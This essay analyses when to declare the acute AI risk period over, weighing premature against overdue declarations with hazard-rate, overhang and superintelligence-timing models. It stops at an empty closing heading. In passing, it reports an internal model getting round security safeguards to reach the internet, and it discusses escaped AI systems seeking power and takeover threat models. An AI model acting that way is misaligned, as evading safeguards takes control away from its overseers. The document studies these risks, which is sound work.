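# Declaring the acute AI risk period over: the costs of declaring too early and too late

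## What it means to declare the acute AI risk period over

The acute risk period is the time during which someone could cause an irrecoverable global catastrophe soon after learning to build sufficiently advanced AI. People who expect such a period often want emergency measures, such as halts on development, limits on computing power, inspections, and special powers for the state. Most of them intend these measures to be temporary, so a person or body with authority would eventually have to decide that the danger has passed and declare the period over. The authority could do this too early, while someone could still cause the catastrophe, or too late, after the restrictions are no longer needed. Nobody has yet made such a declaration for AI, and the measures it would end are mostly still proposals.

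### Where the phrase comes from

The term comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. In December 2017 it included a short account of its strategic outlook in an appeal for donations (MIRI 2017). MIRI reasons backwards from the outcome it wants, a good long-run future. Nobody can yet say with confidence what such a future looks like, and anyone who rushed to lock one in would probably get it badly wrong. People therefore first need a "stable period" in which to build up knowledge and judgement, and that period can't begin until the acute risk period ends. As long as artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can) threatens an existential catastrophe within decades, people have to make irreversible choices in a hurry.

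MIRI also guessed how the acute risk period would end. A careful project would build an AGI with only the capabilities needed for a small set of science and engineering tasks, and would use it to develop some technology that removed the danger. The post *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* later corrected readers who took this for MIRI's own plan, explaining that MIRI meant it as the most likely way a good outcome would come about, if one did.

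Rob Bensinger of MIRI later defined the phrase more sharply. In his definition, the acute risk period is the time when the world is in danger of someone destroying it as soon as they work out how to build AGI, or as soon as hardware becomes powerful enough. The stable period begins once no one can destroy the world with AGI, and it lasts until people have worked out how to make the long-term future go well. A scientific breakthrough therefore does not end the acute risk period. Even if researchers discovered how to build a safe system, the danger would continue until somebody used that discovery to stop less careful builders from destroying the world, so a government that lifted its restrictions on the day of the breakthrough would be acting too soon.

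By 2024 the organisation had changed course. MIRI (2024) thought it very unlikely that safety research would succeed in time, and sought an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, had changed drastically. The end of the danger is much harder to recognise under this plan than in the 2017 account, where it comes when someone deploys a technology, because somebody has to judge when people understand enough to lift the halt. MIRI acknowledged in a footnote that regulators may struggle to tell when it has become safe to proceed. Nate Soares, who had recently been MIRI's executive director, is cited there as suggesting that people pursue human brain emulation or the enhancement of human intelligence instead, partly because success would be easier to recognise. MIRI also calls a future in which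 humanity never builds superintelligence an enormous tragedy, so it does not regard a permanent halt as the safe choice.

### Measures proposed and measures in force

Two other MIRI researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), sketch in detail what the emergency might involve. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they propose that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI work everywhere. Using it would begin a "Halt", a global moratorium that lasts until the field has "justified confidence" that it can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. Enforcement would rely on controlling advanced computer chips, since training a powerful system takes many of them and large numbers are easy to detect and count. States would agree on a list of prohibited activities, and would send inspectors or check computer logs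 when initial monitoring raised suspicion.

Barnett and Scher use the word "acute" more narrowly than Bensinger does. Their "acute risk mitigation" is only the first stage of a Halt, the response to an immediate emergency such as an AI system that has escaped its developers and is trying to gain power. A pause of months or years follows, and then the long moratorium. A government that had shut down the escaped system could truthfully announce that it had dealt with the acute risk in their sense, even if most of the acute risk period in Bensinger's sense still lay ahead.

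No general halt on AI development is in force in early December 2026. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reported in June that a US executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable models before release. The arrangement is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026). Legislators have proposed going much further. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom that would ban superintelligent AI. One American bill, which has not become law, would make the ban permanent and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban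 AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

Most of the current restraint comes from the companies. In September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 30 November Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. It also adopted a 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the state of the art and using that model in research on its successors. Lotz (2026) reported both companies' steps in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a longer wait of 60 to 90 days written into law (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

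Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes that line and disagrees. He wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a hard push for an international deal. They disagree about whether to enter an emergency regime at all, and how to leave one has received much less attention.

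### Three events, four cases

People often conflate three events when they say an emergency is "over". The danger may have ended, which is a fact about the world that nobody may have noticed. An authority may have decided to declare it ended. The authority may also have lifted the emergency measures, so that laboratories can train what they like and inspections stop. In a well-run case, these events happen in that order and close together, but any of them can happen without the others.

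Before declaring the acute risk period over, an authority has to establish that the world would remain safe without the emergency measures, whether because of some protective technology, as in MIRI's 2017 story, or because ordinary institutions have become able to cope. Suppose nobody can build a catastrophic system because inspectors watch every large cluster of chips. The world is then fairly safe, but the acute risk period isn't over, since the danger would return when the inspectors left.

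Taking the declaration and the lifting together for the moment, there are four possible cases.

| | No declaration, measures continue | Declaration, measures end |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger persists** | Correct: the restrictions still serve their purpose | Premature declaration: people lose protection they still need |
| **Danger is over** | Overdue declaration: people bear the restrictions for nothing | Correct: normal life resumes |

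A declaration is premature if an authority makes it while the acute risk persists, and overdue if the authority makes it, or is still withholding it, after the risk has ended. A premature declaration requires an act, but a declaration can become overdue without the authority doing anything. An authority that has rightly kept its restrictions for ten years is in error once the danger ends. Since nobody can observe that moment directly, almost any correct declaration will come at least a little late, so the main concern is how long the delay lasts. If an authority declares two years too early and nothing terrible happens, the declaration becomes true when the risk ends, but the world has gone through two years of risk that it could have avoided.

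Barnett and Scher describe a similar tradeoff at the start of an emergency. They note that an Off Switch has to be used in time but that false alarms could be costly, and they leave how to balance the two as an open research question. Lifting a halt too early exposes people to the same danger as starting it too late, while lifting it too late has the same kind of cost as a false alarm, but one that grows with every month of delay.

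### Danger as a rate

The table treats danger as something either present or absent, and real danger comes in degrees. The usual way to express the degree is a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Take a hazard rate of 1 percent a month. The chance of getting through one month is 0.99, and the chance of getting through twelve in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, or about 0.886. The chance of a catastrophe within the year is the remainder, about 11 percent. (Simple addition would give 12, but the later months only matter if the world has survived the earlier ones.)

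No plausible safety programme would bring the hazard rate to zero. Amodei concedes this in the essay that Lotz reported, writing that the right choices can make the risks "very small". "Over" therefore has to mean that the hazard rate has fallen below some level and would stay below it once the measures were gone. Science can help to estimate the rate, but the acceptable level is a choice, so two people who agree on every estimate may still disagree about whether the acute risk period has ended. To make its declaration checkable, an authority would have to name the level in advance.

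### Cases that strain the definitions

A declaration is correct if the danger is over, but it is justified only if the evidence its makers had met the standard of proof, meaning how probable it must be that the danger is over before anyone may declare. Suppose a new government lifts a halt without consulting any evidence, because it promised voters that it would, and the danger happens to have ended a year earlier. The declaration was reckless, even though it belongs in the correct cell of the table.

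A second kind of luck is easier to mistake for being right. If a government lifts the halt while the hazard rate is still 1 percent a month, and the next year passes without incident, its supporters will say it was right. But at that rate about 89 in 100 such years would pass without incident, so one of them is very weak evidence that the danger was over. The declaration was premature regardless of how the year turned out.

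A justified declaration can still be premature. An authority might set its standard at 95 percent, gather evidence honestly, and declare when it reaches 95 percent. If its probabilities are sound, one in twenty such declarations will be premature. These do as much harm as any other premature declaration, though the people who made them may have done nothing wrong. Any standard short of certainty produces some errors of this kind, and how many to accept depends on how much harm premature and overdue declarations each do. An authority can also act reasonably and declare too late, if it keeps a halt going because it cannot yet show that the danger has passed, when in fact it has. If MIRI is right that regulators will have trouble recognising the threshold, this may well be the most common form of overdue declaration, with restrictions staying in place for years longer than they need to.

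A government can declare the period over and still keep its emergency powers. The president might announce that the emergency has ended while the licensing office keeps its veto and the inspectors keep their access. This is a declaration in name only, because a full declaration ends the measures, and the costs of declaring too late continue for every emergency power that remains. Keeping some measures can still be reasonable if the authority justifies each one by a danger that still exists. Barnett and Scher expect an Off Switch to have several levels, and an authority could sensibly step down through them, ending the ban on training first and the monitoring of chips last.

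In the last case, the measures end without anyone declaring the period over. A statute expires, or a treaty's members stop paying for inspections. Anthropic's 14-day wait similarly ends after a fixed time, whether or not anyone has found the model safe. If a larger measure lapses while the danger persists, people are as exposed as they would be after a premature declaration, but no official has weighed the evidence or taken responsibility for the decision. Whether measures should lapse or continue by default when nobody proves anything is best considered alongside the burden of proof and the proposed terms for lifting a ban.

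Some measures stop working while they are still formally in effect. Barnett and Scher point out that better algorithms may greatly reduce the computing power that a dangerous system needs. A limit on large chip clusters could then remain law unchanged for a decade and, by the end, restrain only people who were never a threat, because a dangerous project could use hardware too small for the limit to cover.

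## What is lost if the declaration comes too early

Any damage from a premature declaration comes later, from what people do once the measures are gone. The amount depends largely on how soon somebody notices the mistake and can act on it.

### From the declaration to the restored danger

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) details the kind of halt that a declaration would end. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs, measured in computing operations, and restrict dangerous research. Because the parties don't trust each other, it would track AI chips to check compliance.

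Suppose the coalition lifts these measures while the danger persists. Companies still own their chips, so they could start large training runs almost at once. The inspectors take other jobs, and within a year or two the records of who holds which chips are out of date. The hazard rate climbs back towards what it would have been without the measures, and nobody is responsible for monitoring it. An accident or a leak might reveal the mistake, but it might also stay hidden until the catastrophe.

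Even a government that notices a problem needs time to act. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues that Washington could restrain American companies with very little setup time because it needs no other country's consent. International measures are slower because governments have to agree on details such as who the auditors will be. Without preparation, each government might have to switch off most of its AI chips until the others could verify what it was doing. A coalition that had dissolved its inspectorate would be nearly that unprepared.

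### How long the error lasts

Write *h* for the hazard rate per month after the lifting, and *T* for the number of months until the measures are working again. *T* includes both the time it takes to notice the error and the time it takes to reimpose the measures. If *h* stays constant, the chance of a catastrophe in that period is

1 − exp(−*hT*)

where exp(−*hT*) is the chance of getting through all *T* months safely. This is the same idea as multiplying the monthly chances of survival together, except that the danger runs continuously instead of in monthly steps. Multiplying the result by the size of the loss gives the expected loss.

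| Hazard rate after lifting | Months until measures work again | *hT* | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a month | 12 | 0.12 | about 11 percent |
| 2 percent a month | 18 | 0.36 | about 30 percent |
| 5 percent a month | 18 | 0.90 | about 59 percent |

Nobody has measured these rates, and estimates vary widely. The AI Futures Project offers 1 percent a month as an example of a legal cap on the risk from each company. In the same worked example, the chance of irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent during an unregulated 18-month "takeoff", the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. That averages 7.7 percent a month, higher than any rate in the table. The group says it is highly uncertain and gives the numbers only for illustration. Someone who estimated the rate at 0.1 percent a month would get a chance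 of less than 2 percent over the same 18 months.

The monthly risk of catastrophe would probably rise gradually after restrictions are lifted, since companies need time to build stronger systems. Suppose it rises steadily from zero to 4 percent over 18 months. The chance of catastrophe over the whole period is then about 30 percent, the same as with a constant monthly risk of 2 percent. Over the first six months, however, it is only about 4 percent, compared with 11 percent at the constant rate. In this case, an authority that corrects its error early avoids most of the risk, while one that takes 18 months avoids very little.

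### Danger from having a system and danger from building one

So far *h* has been a single number. In two papers built on one model, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan splits it in two, a distinction he credits to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. State hazard comes from the models that people already use. Any of them could act against its developers' wishes on any day, so this danger adds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from building a stronger model, because nobody can be sure beforehand how it will behave. This danger adds up with each unit of capability gained, so in Gan's model a given advance carries the same step hazard whether a laboratory makes it in a month or a year.

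A halt on development stops step hazard but leaves state hazard, because people go on using the models that already exist. A declaration that lifts the halt therefore brings back step hazard first, and state hazard rises only later, as stronger models come into use. If the authority notices its mistake before any laboratory has made much progress, it has lost very little. If it notices afterwards, a new halt will prevent further steps, but the stronger models remain, and someone may have stolen copies. State hazard is then higher under the second halt than it was under the first, and the formula's *T* has no clear end.

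Under step hazard, lifting a halt too early may not add to the total risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider a series of risky experiments, each with a fixed chance of ending in disaster. Running the experiments sooner leaves the total chance of disaster unchanged. On that assumption, a government that lifts a halt two years early brings the danger forward without adding to it, provided its laboratories would have taken the same steps later and known no more when they did. The early declaration lowers the odds of survival only if those two years would have made the steps safer.

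Most supporters of a halt believe that they would. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual rate multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. In the takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, that lowers the chance to about 40 percent, so giving up the year would raise it by some 35 percentage points. But Gan set the productivity of safety research to make the model reproduce the AI Futures Project's guess of 40 percent under regulation, so the factor of 0.36 depends on that guess. If safety research were far less productive, giving up a year of it would raise the chance of catastrophe by far less.

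Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a more radical objection to waiting. If the hazard rate depends on the level of technology, and the current level is dangerous, then a civilisation that stays there forever will eventually suffer a catastrophe, however small the constant hazard. Moving quickly through the dangerous levels to safer ones can therefore reduce the total risk. This would favour lifting an AI halt early, but they limit the result to cases where all technologies speed up together. In their counterexample, a dangerous technology accelerates while protective policies improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Lifting a halt looks more like the counterexample, because capability research would speed up sharply that day, while safety research, which was allowed all along, would not.

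### Overhang

If computing power and better methods accumulate during a halt, a laboratory can use them all at once when it resumes work, and capability may jump. This accumulated potential is known as an overhang.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) how much faster a runaway burst of AI progress would be after a pause. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal in which the United States and China pause progress in AI software from about 2030 but keep building data centres. Forethought calculates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst about five times faster. A hundredfold is two such increases, so a burst that began in 2033 would run 25 times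 faster than one before the pause, and one that began in 2040 would run about 600 times faster. A burst that would have taken a year before the pause would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Researchers would also have discovered and published algorithms that the regulators had banned, and a laboratory could use those almost immediately.

A mistaken declaration would release the same stock as the collapsed deal Forethought has in mind. It would also leave far less margin for *T* in the formula. If the dangerous part is over in two weeks, an authority that takes a month to notice and two months to respond will act too late.

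Measures also become harder to reimpose. Plan A's remedy for overhang is for each side to build its new data centres where the other could destroy them if the deal broke down. Forethought doubts that a government would order the destruction. By then the data centres, chip factories and robots at stake could make up most of the physical economy, and Nvidia has already lobbied successfully to remove export controls on its chips. An authority that had openly lifted a halt would be in an even worse position, because companies would have invested after it told them the emergency was over.

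How much of this applies depends on the kind of halt. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a laboratory that resumes work would end up somewhere between catching up with where it would have been anyway and continuing at its old rate, delayed by the full length of the pause. AI Impacts also asks whether the limits end suddenly or gradually. Barnett and Scher expect the list of permitted activities to grow during a moratorium as understanding improves, in which case the final declaration would lift relatively few restrictions at once. Hardware accumulates only if people keep building it, so Forethought leans towards a different plan, which combines a ban on new computing power and chip factories with slow progress in software.

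Overhang can even reduce risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan takes the extreme case where safety research achieves nothing and a laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff. The pause adds only 0.028 to cumulative state hazard because the early models are not very dangerous. When the laboratory resumes, its extra computing power carries it through the later, more dangerous levels faster than it would have without the pause, which cuts cumulative hazard by 0.201. The chance of catastrophe over the takeoff falls by nearly 5 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 increases the risk instead, because the laboratory has a more dangerous model in use while it waits.

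This result assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, so that going twice as fast for half as long is equally dangerous. If doubling the speed more than doubled the hazard, for instance because people had no time to study one model before the next arrived, a rapid catch-up could add risk. Much of the disagreement about overhang is over whether this assumption holds, and there is no good evidence either way. Forethought adds that people who already think a runaway burst is 99 percent likely to end in extinction should care little about its speed. Overhang matters most to someone who expects no such burst by default and puts the risk of extinction at around 10 percent, because for that person the halt itself may have created the danger that follows when it is lifted.

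*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, goes further, arguing that a badly run slowdown can leave the world worse off than no slowdown. It may use up the political will for restraint and the lead over rivals while computing power accumulates. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) likewise warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Still, the Plan A co-author takes the buildup of computing power seriously and would pause anyway, personally estimating a 50 percent chance of a great future with a crude ten-year slowdown, against 20 percent with none.

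### A shrinking time to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* connects overhang to the time available for correcting an error. Gan models an agreed pause between two rival countries and asks how long one would have to react if the other secretly broke it. In the model, one country starts six months ahead, and computing power doubles every six months with or without a pause. The follower advances through its own research and by absorbing the leader's discoveries. As the gap closes, there is less left to absorb, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

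That figure is for a follower that begins cheating at the start of the pause. One that begins 12 months in needs only 8.61 months, and one that begins at 24 months needs 5.74, because followers that start later have more computing power.

These numbers measure how long a secret programme takes to reach the level at which the leader froze, and so how long the leader has to discover the programme and restart its own work. If the programme catches up, that is not a disaster in itself, because the leader has had models of that strength all along. Gan treats it as the loss of a strategic position, which he acknowledges is an assumption. In his simulation, a leader that waits the full 36 months and is overtaken still reaches the end of the takeoff first.

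Gan then calculates how long the two countries would keep such an agreement voluntarily. To deter a breach, monitoring must turn up evidence of cheating at an average monthly rate of at least 0.383 divided by the response time in months. The 0.383 reflects how tempting a breach is under the payoffs he assumes. Neither country will pay for a rate above 0.0556, because past that point monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. The required rate reaches that maximum 18.9 months into the pause, when the response time has fallen to 6.89 months, and the agreement ends. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never start. Gan has no evidence for the payoffs and describes them as illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

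The agreement needs surprisingly little monitoring to work. At the start of the pause, that much monitoring would take about 31 months on average to produce a finding, and a secret programme would have a 68 percent chance of catching up before it was detected. This is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but it is a poor way to find a programme that has gone ahead regardless. Under the same formula, cutting the programme's chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the most that either country would pay for.

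Despite the shrinking times, longer pauses lower the risk in Gan's model if both countries comply, because safety research continues throughout. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent when both race, 27 percent after a 12-month pause, 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff also ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance is 79 percent after a 24-month pause and 99 percent when both race.

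Gan models a secret breach of a halt, not an open lifting of one. After a declaration, everyone would know that development had resumed, but discovering that it was still dangerous would take time. The effect of growing computing power still applies, though. The later an authority lifts a halt of this kind, the more its laboratories know about safety, but the less time anyone has to correct the decision if the laboratories still don't know enough.

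### Errors that people can undo

Some people think a premature declaration is worse than an overdue one because it could lead to human extinction, which would leave nobody to correct the mistake. They argue that an authority that has waited too long can still lift its measures, though this is doubtful once restrictions have become entrenched. The argument holds only if the remaining danger is large, lifting the measures would lead to catastrophe, and any warning would come too late for the authority to restore them.

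A declaration can be premature by a narrow margin, so the danger need not be large. If the acceptable level is 0.1 percent a month and the true rate is 0.15, the chance of catastrophe over 18 months of error is under 3 percent. That would be a terrible risk in aviation, but it is far below 59 percent. A careful authority would probably make more errors of this size than larger ones, because it is easier to mistake a small danger for none. But it can't be sure which kind it has made. Even people who design halts don't expect them to make the risk negligible. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent if something like Plan A goes ahead, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

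The declaration is also responsible only for the danger that lifting the measures adds. If the measures had held the hazard to 0.2 percent a month and it rises to 1 percent without them, the chance of catastrophe over a year goes from about 2 percent to 11, and the declaration accounts for the 9 points in between. The less effective the measures were, the smaller the difference. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal at around 20 percent, and quotes a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or badly degrading within ten years. An authority gives up less by ending protection that may well have failed anyway.

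How much is lost therefore depends mostly on whether a warning would come in time. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it wouldn't. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause and fix the design, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers don't understand their models well enough to do the same when one misbehaves. An AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, and any lesser disaster would come from a weaker system, so people might draw the wrong lesson from it. They might also draw no lesson. After COVID, governments did not ban the riskiest research on viruses, even though many scientists thought a laboratory leak was possible.

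Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the moment that matters is when people can no longer change the outcome, which may come years before any AI visibly takes control. By then, AI systems might be earning so much money that no government could win enough support to restrain them. An authority that had declared the risk period over too early could then discover its error while still functioning normally, but be unable to correct it.

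A commenter on that essay replies that a point of no return depends on the means of intervening, just as the point at which it is too late to catch a falling ball depends on the strength of the net. Likewise, if the authority keeps the chip registry and a trained inspectorate after it lifts the training limits, it can still correct a mistaken declaration that it could not have corrected if it had dismantled everything at once.

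With that kind of preparation, many early errors would probably be recoverable. People sometimes get a warning before a catastrophe and respond to it. In a small example, OpenAI delayed training in September after a security breach by one of its own models. In a larger one from public health, Ebola returned to Liberia after officials had declared it over, and they had to respond and declare it over again. If the authority had to reverse its declaration, it would lose some credibility and companies would lose investments they had made in good faith, but people can recover from both losses.

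Extinction is the worst possible result of declaring too early, but not every premature declaration leads to it. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent for each month without the authority's measures, restoring them after six months means a total risk of about 11 percent, compared with 30 percent after 18 months. The authority has time to reverse its decision only if the danger grows slowly enough for people to see it coming, and after a long halt with a large overhang it may not.

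## Benefits forgone if the declaration comes too late

Emergency measures kept in place after the acute risk period has ended hold back benefits without protecting anyone from that risk. The largest losses would come from delaying superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human minds at almost everything. Bostrom expects it to cure diseases, reverse ageing, and help people avoid wars and defend themselves against new bioweapons. About 62 million people die every year. If superintelligence would have saved a tenth of them, a declaration that came one year late would lead to more than six million avoidable deaths.

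### What people would still have during a halt

Many proposed halts stop companies from building stronger models but let people keep using existing ones. Doctors and scientists, for example, would find new uses for them. A commenter on the forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* predicts that even if AI stopped getting smarter at its 2027 level, the economy would grow by more than 5 percent a year as people adapted it to robotics and other work. That is one person's guess, but any such growth would reduce the cost of delay. Suppose the economy would grow by 10 percent a year with unrestricted AI and by 5 percent with frozen AI. After ten needless years of a halt, incomes would be 37 percent lower than they could have been. Ignoring the gains from existing AI and assuming 2 percent growth during the halt would put the shortfall at 53 percent.

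Most of this economic loss is only a delay. When the halt ends, growth speeds up, and in this example people reach each level of income about five years later than they would have without the halt. But someone who died of cancer in the ninth year never benefits, so the harm from an overdue declaration is mainly medical. Existing AI could reduce that harm if it led to better medicine during the halt. Bostrom doubts that this would happen quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then take years to reach most patients. But he gives an example in which people become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then expose them to about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now.

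Superintelligence might also protect people from other disasters, though a short delay probably adds little risk from them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 from climate change, and 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes. On those figures, a year's delay adds two or three thousandths of a percentage point to the risk. The paper's guess is that a year of safety research cuts the risk from AI by a whole percentage point, so waiting is clearly worthwhile while AI remains dangerous. Once that danger has passed, more research no longer reduces the risk from AI, and waiting only adds the small risk from other disasters.

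These estimates leave out the most worrying cases. The same paper's main reason for hurrying is the danger from future technologies such as synthetic biology, which might let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. Ord's figures also cover only disasters from which humanity never recovers, but Bostrom pointed out to one reader that a large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would be devastating for people alive today even if civilisation later recovered. A prompt declaration wouldn't help with everything, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that some problems will arise before superintelligence is there to solve them.

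### Surgery for a fatal condition

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is the most detailed attempt to work out what people alive now lose through delay. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having bypass surgery for severe heart disease. He objects to the common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play roulette is safe. The operation may kill the patient at once, but without it the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and the risk accumulates. The patient can also postpone the operation in the hope of finding a better surgeon, but may die while waiting.

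His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

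(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

This result depends heavily on how much superintelligence would lengthen and improve people's lives. If it added only 20 years, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the break-even risk would be 67 percent.

The 97 percent is easy to misread as a risk worth taking. One reader noticed that a footnote by Bostrom lets *x* mean the share of the population that dies. By the same arithmetic, it would be better to kill 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find abhorrent. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not whether the risk is acceptable, because it leaves out how unequally the years are shared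 and the possibility that a person's thousandth year is worth less than their fiftieth. That is a fair answer, but it makes the 97 percent unsuitable as a guide to policy.

### How long to wait

A patient who expects surgery to improve may do best to wait. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at a constant rate of 1 in 40. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the year's reduction in risk is worth more than the lives lost during the year. The two balance when the risk has fallen to

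(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

where *m*₀ is the death rate before the launch (0.025), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful one (about 0.0007), and *k* measures the speed of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, *k* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6 percent. Someone who starts at 20 percent should therefore wait only eight months, and someone who starts at 50 percent should wait a little over nine years. Both would then launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

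| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the start | Best wait | Best wait if future years count 3 percent less each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 20 percent | none | none |
| 1 percent | 50 percent | none | 29 years |
| 1 percent | 80 percent | 14 years | 76 years |
| 10 percent | 20 percent | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 10 percent | 50 percent | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 10 percent | 80 percent | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
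| 50 percent | 20 percent | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 50 percent | 80 percent | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |

When safety research is fast, a few years are enough to remove most of the danger. When it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk so little that it is worthwhile only if the initial risk is very high. The longest waits are justified when research moves at an intermediate speed, or when it is slow and the initial risk is very high.

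The last column applies a discount rate, which gives less weight to later benefits. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, less than twice the value of the 40 years people already have, which are worth about 18. With no safety progress, discounting lowers the break-even risk from 97 percent to 44 percent.

A smaller gain in lifespan also lengthens the optimal wait. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60, someone who started at 20 percent risk with 10 percent yearly progress should wait about 11 years instead of eight months. A better life after the launch shortens the wait, but only up to a point. Bostrom shows that even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify an immediate launch if the risk were high enough and falling, because waiting would improve the odds of reaching that future. With 10 percent yearly progress and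 a 3 percent discount rate, this holds when the risk is above about 34 percent.

Assuming a constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. If 1 in 40 people died each year, about 200 million would die in the first year, more than three times the real number, because most people don't die until they are old. With realistic death rates, the eight-month wait in the table becomes roughly ten years. The 97 percent break-even doesn't change, since it depends only on how long people live on average. But the advice to launch within months, which has attracted much of the attention, is far less well supported than the general claim that delay does harm.

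### From a launch to a declaration

Bostrom models the choice of when to launch superintelligence, but an authority that declares the acute risk period over only allows companies to start building it. Applying his models to a declaration requires assuming that lifting the halt leads to a launch after a known delay, that people can't get the same benefits during the halt, and that the danger depends on when the launch happens, not on who launches. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, though he expects the same tradeoffs to hold if AI arrives gradually. The assumption that it doesn't matter who launches seems more doubtful. His decision-maker can pause at the last minute, but after a declaration many companies could resume at once, and a careful company couldn't make the others wait.

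In the models, the best launch date can also come before the danger is over. In the example with 10 percent yearly progress, it comes while there is still a 19 percent chance of catastrophe. An authority that followed this advice would knowingly make a premature declaration, because it judged that the people who would die during a longer halt had more to lose. Bostrom's formula is in effect one way to choose the level of risk at which a declaration is acceptable, and the resulting level is far higher than most people would choose.

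The case is simpler when a declaration is truly overdue, because the risk from AI is already negligible and more waiting can hardly reduce it. With the model's death rate, each needless year of delay shortens the average person's life expectancy by about 34 years. That is a 2.5 percent chance of missing out on 1,400 years, minus the year they live while waiting. With the real death rate, the loss is closer to 10 years. Even if superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of delivering such long lives, people would still lose about as much expected life from each year of delay as they lived during it.

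Some people would lose more than others from a late declaration. The old and the sick may die before the halt ends, and the poor have less to lose and more to gain from sudden abundance, so Bostrom argues that these groups should want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. If society gives extra weight to whoever is worst off, the best date moves earlier still. He also worries that each new generation of officials will be healthy enough to prefer waiting and will find its own reasons to extend a halt. *Nick Bostrom Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a forum post about the paper, predicts the opposite, because Western politicians tend to be old and have a personal interest in rushing.

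### Counting people who don't exist yet

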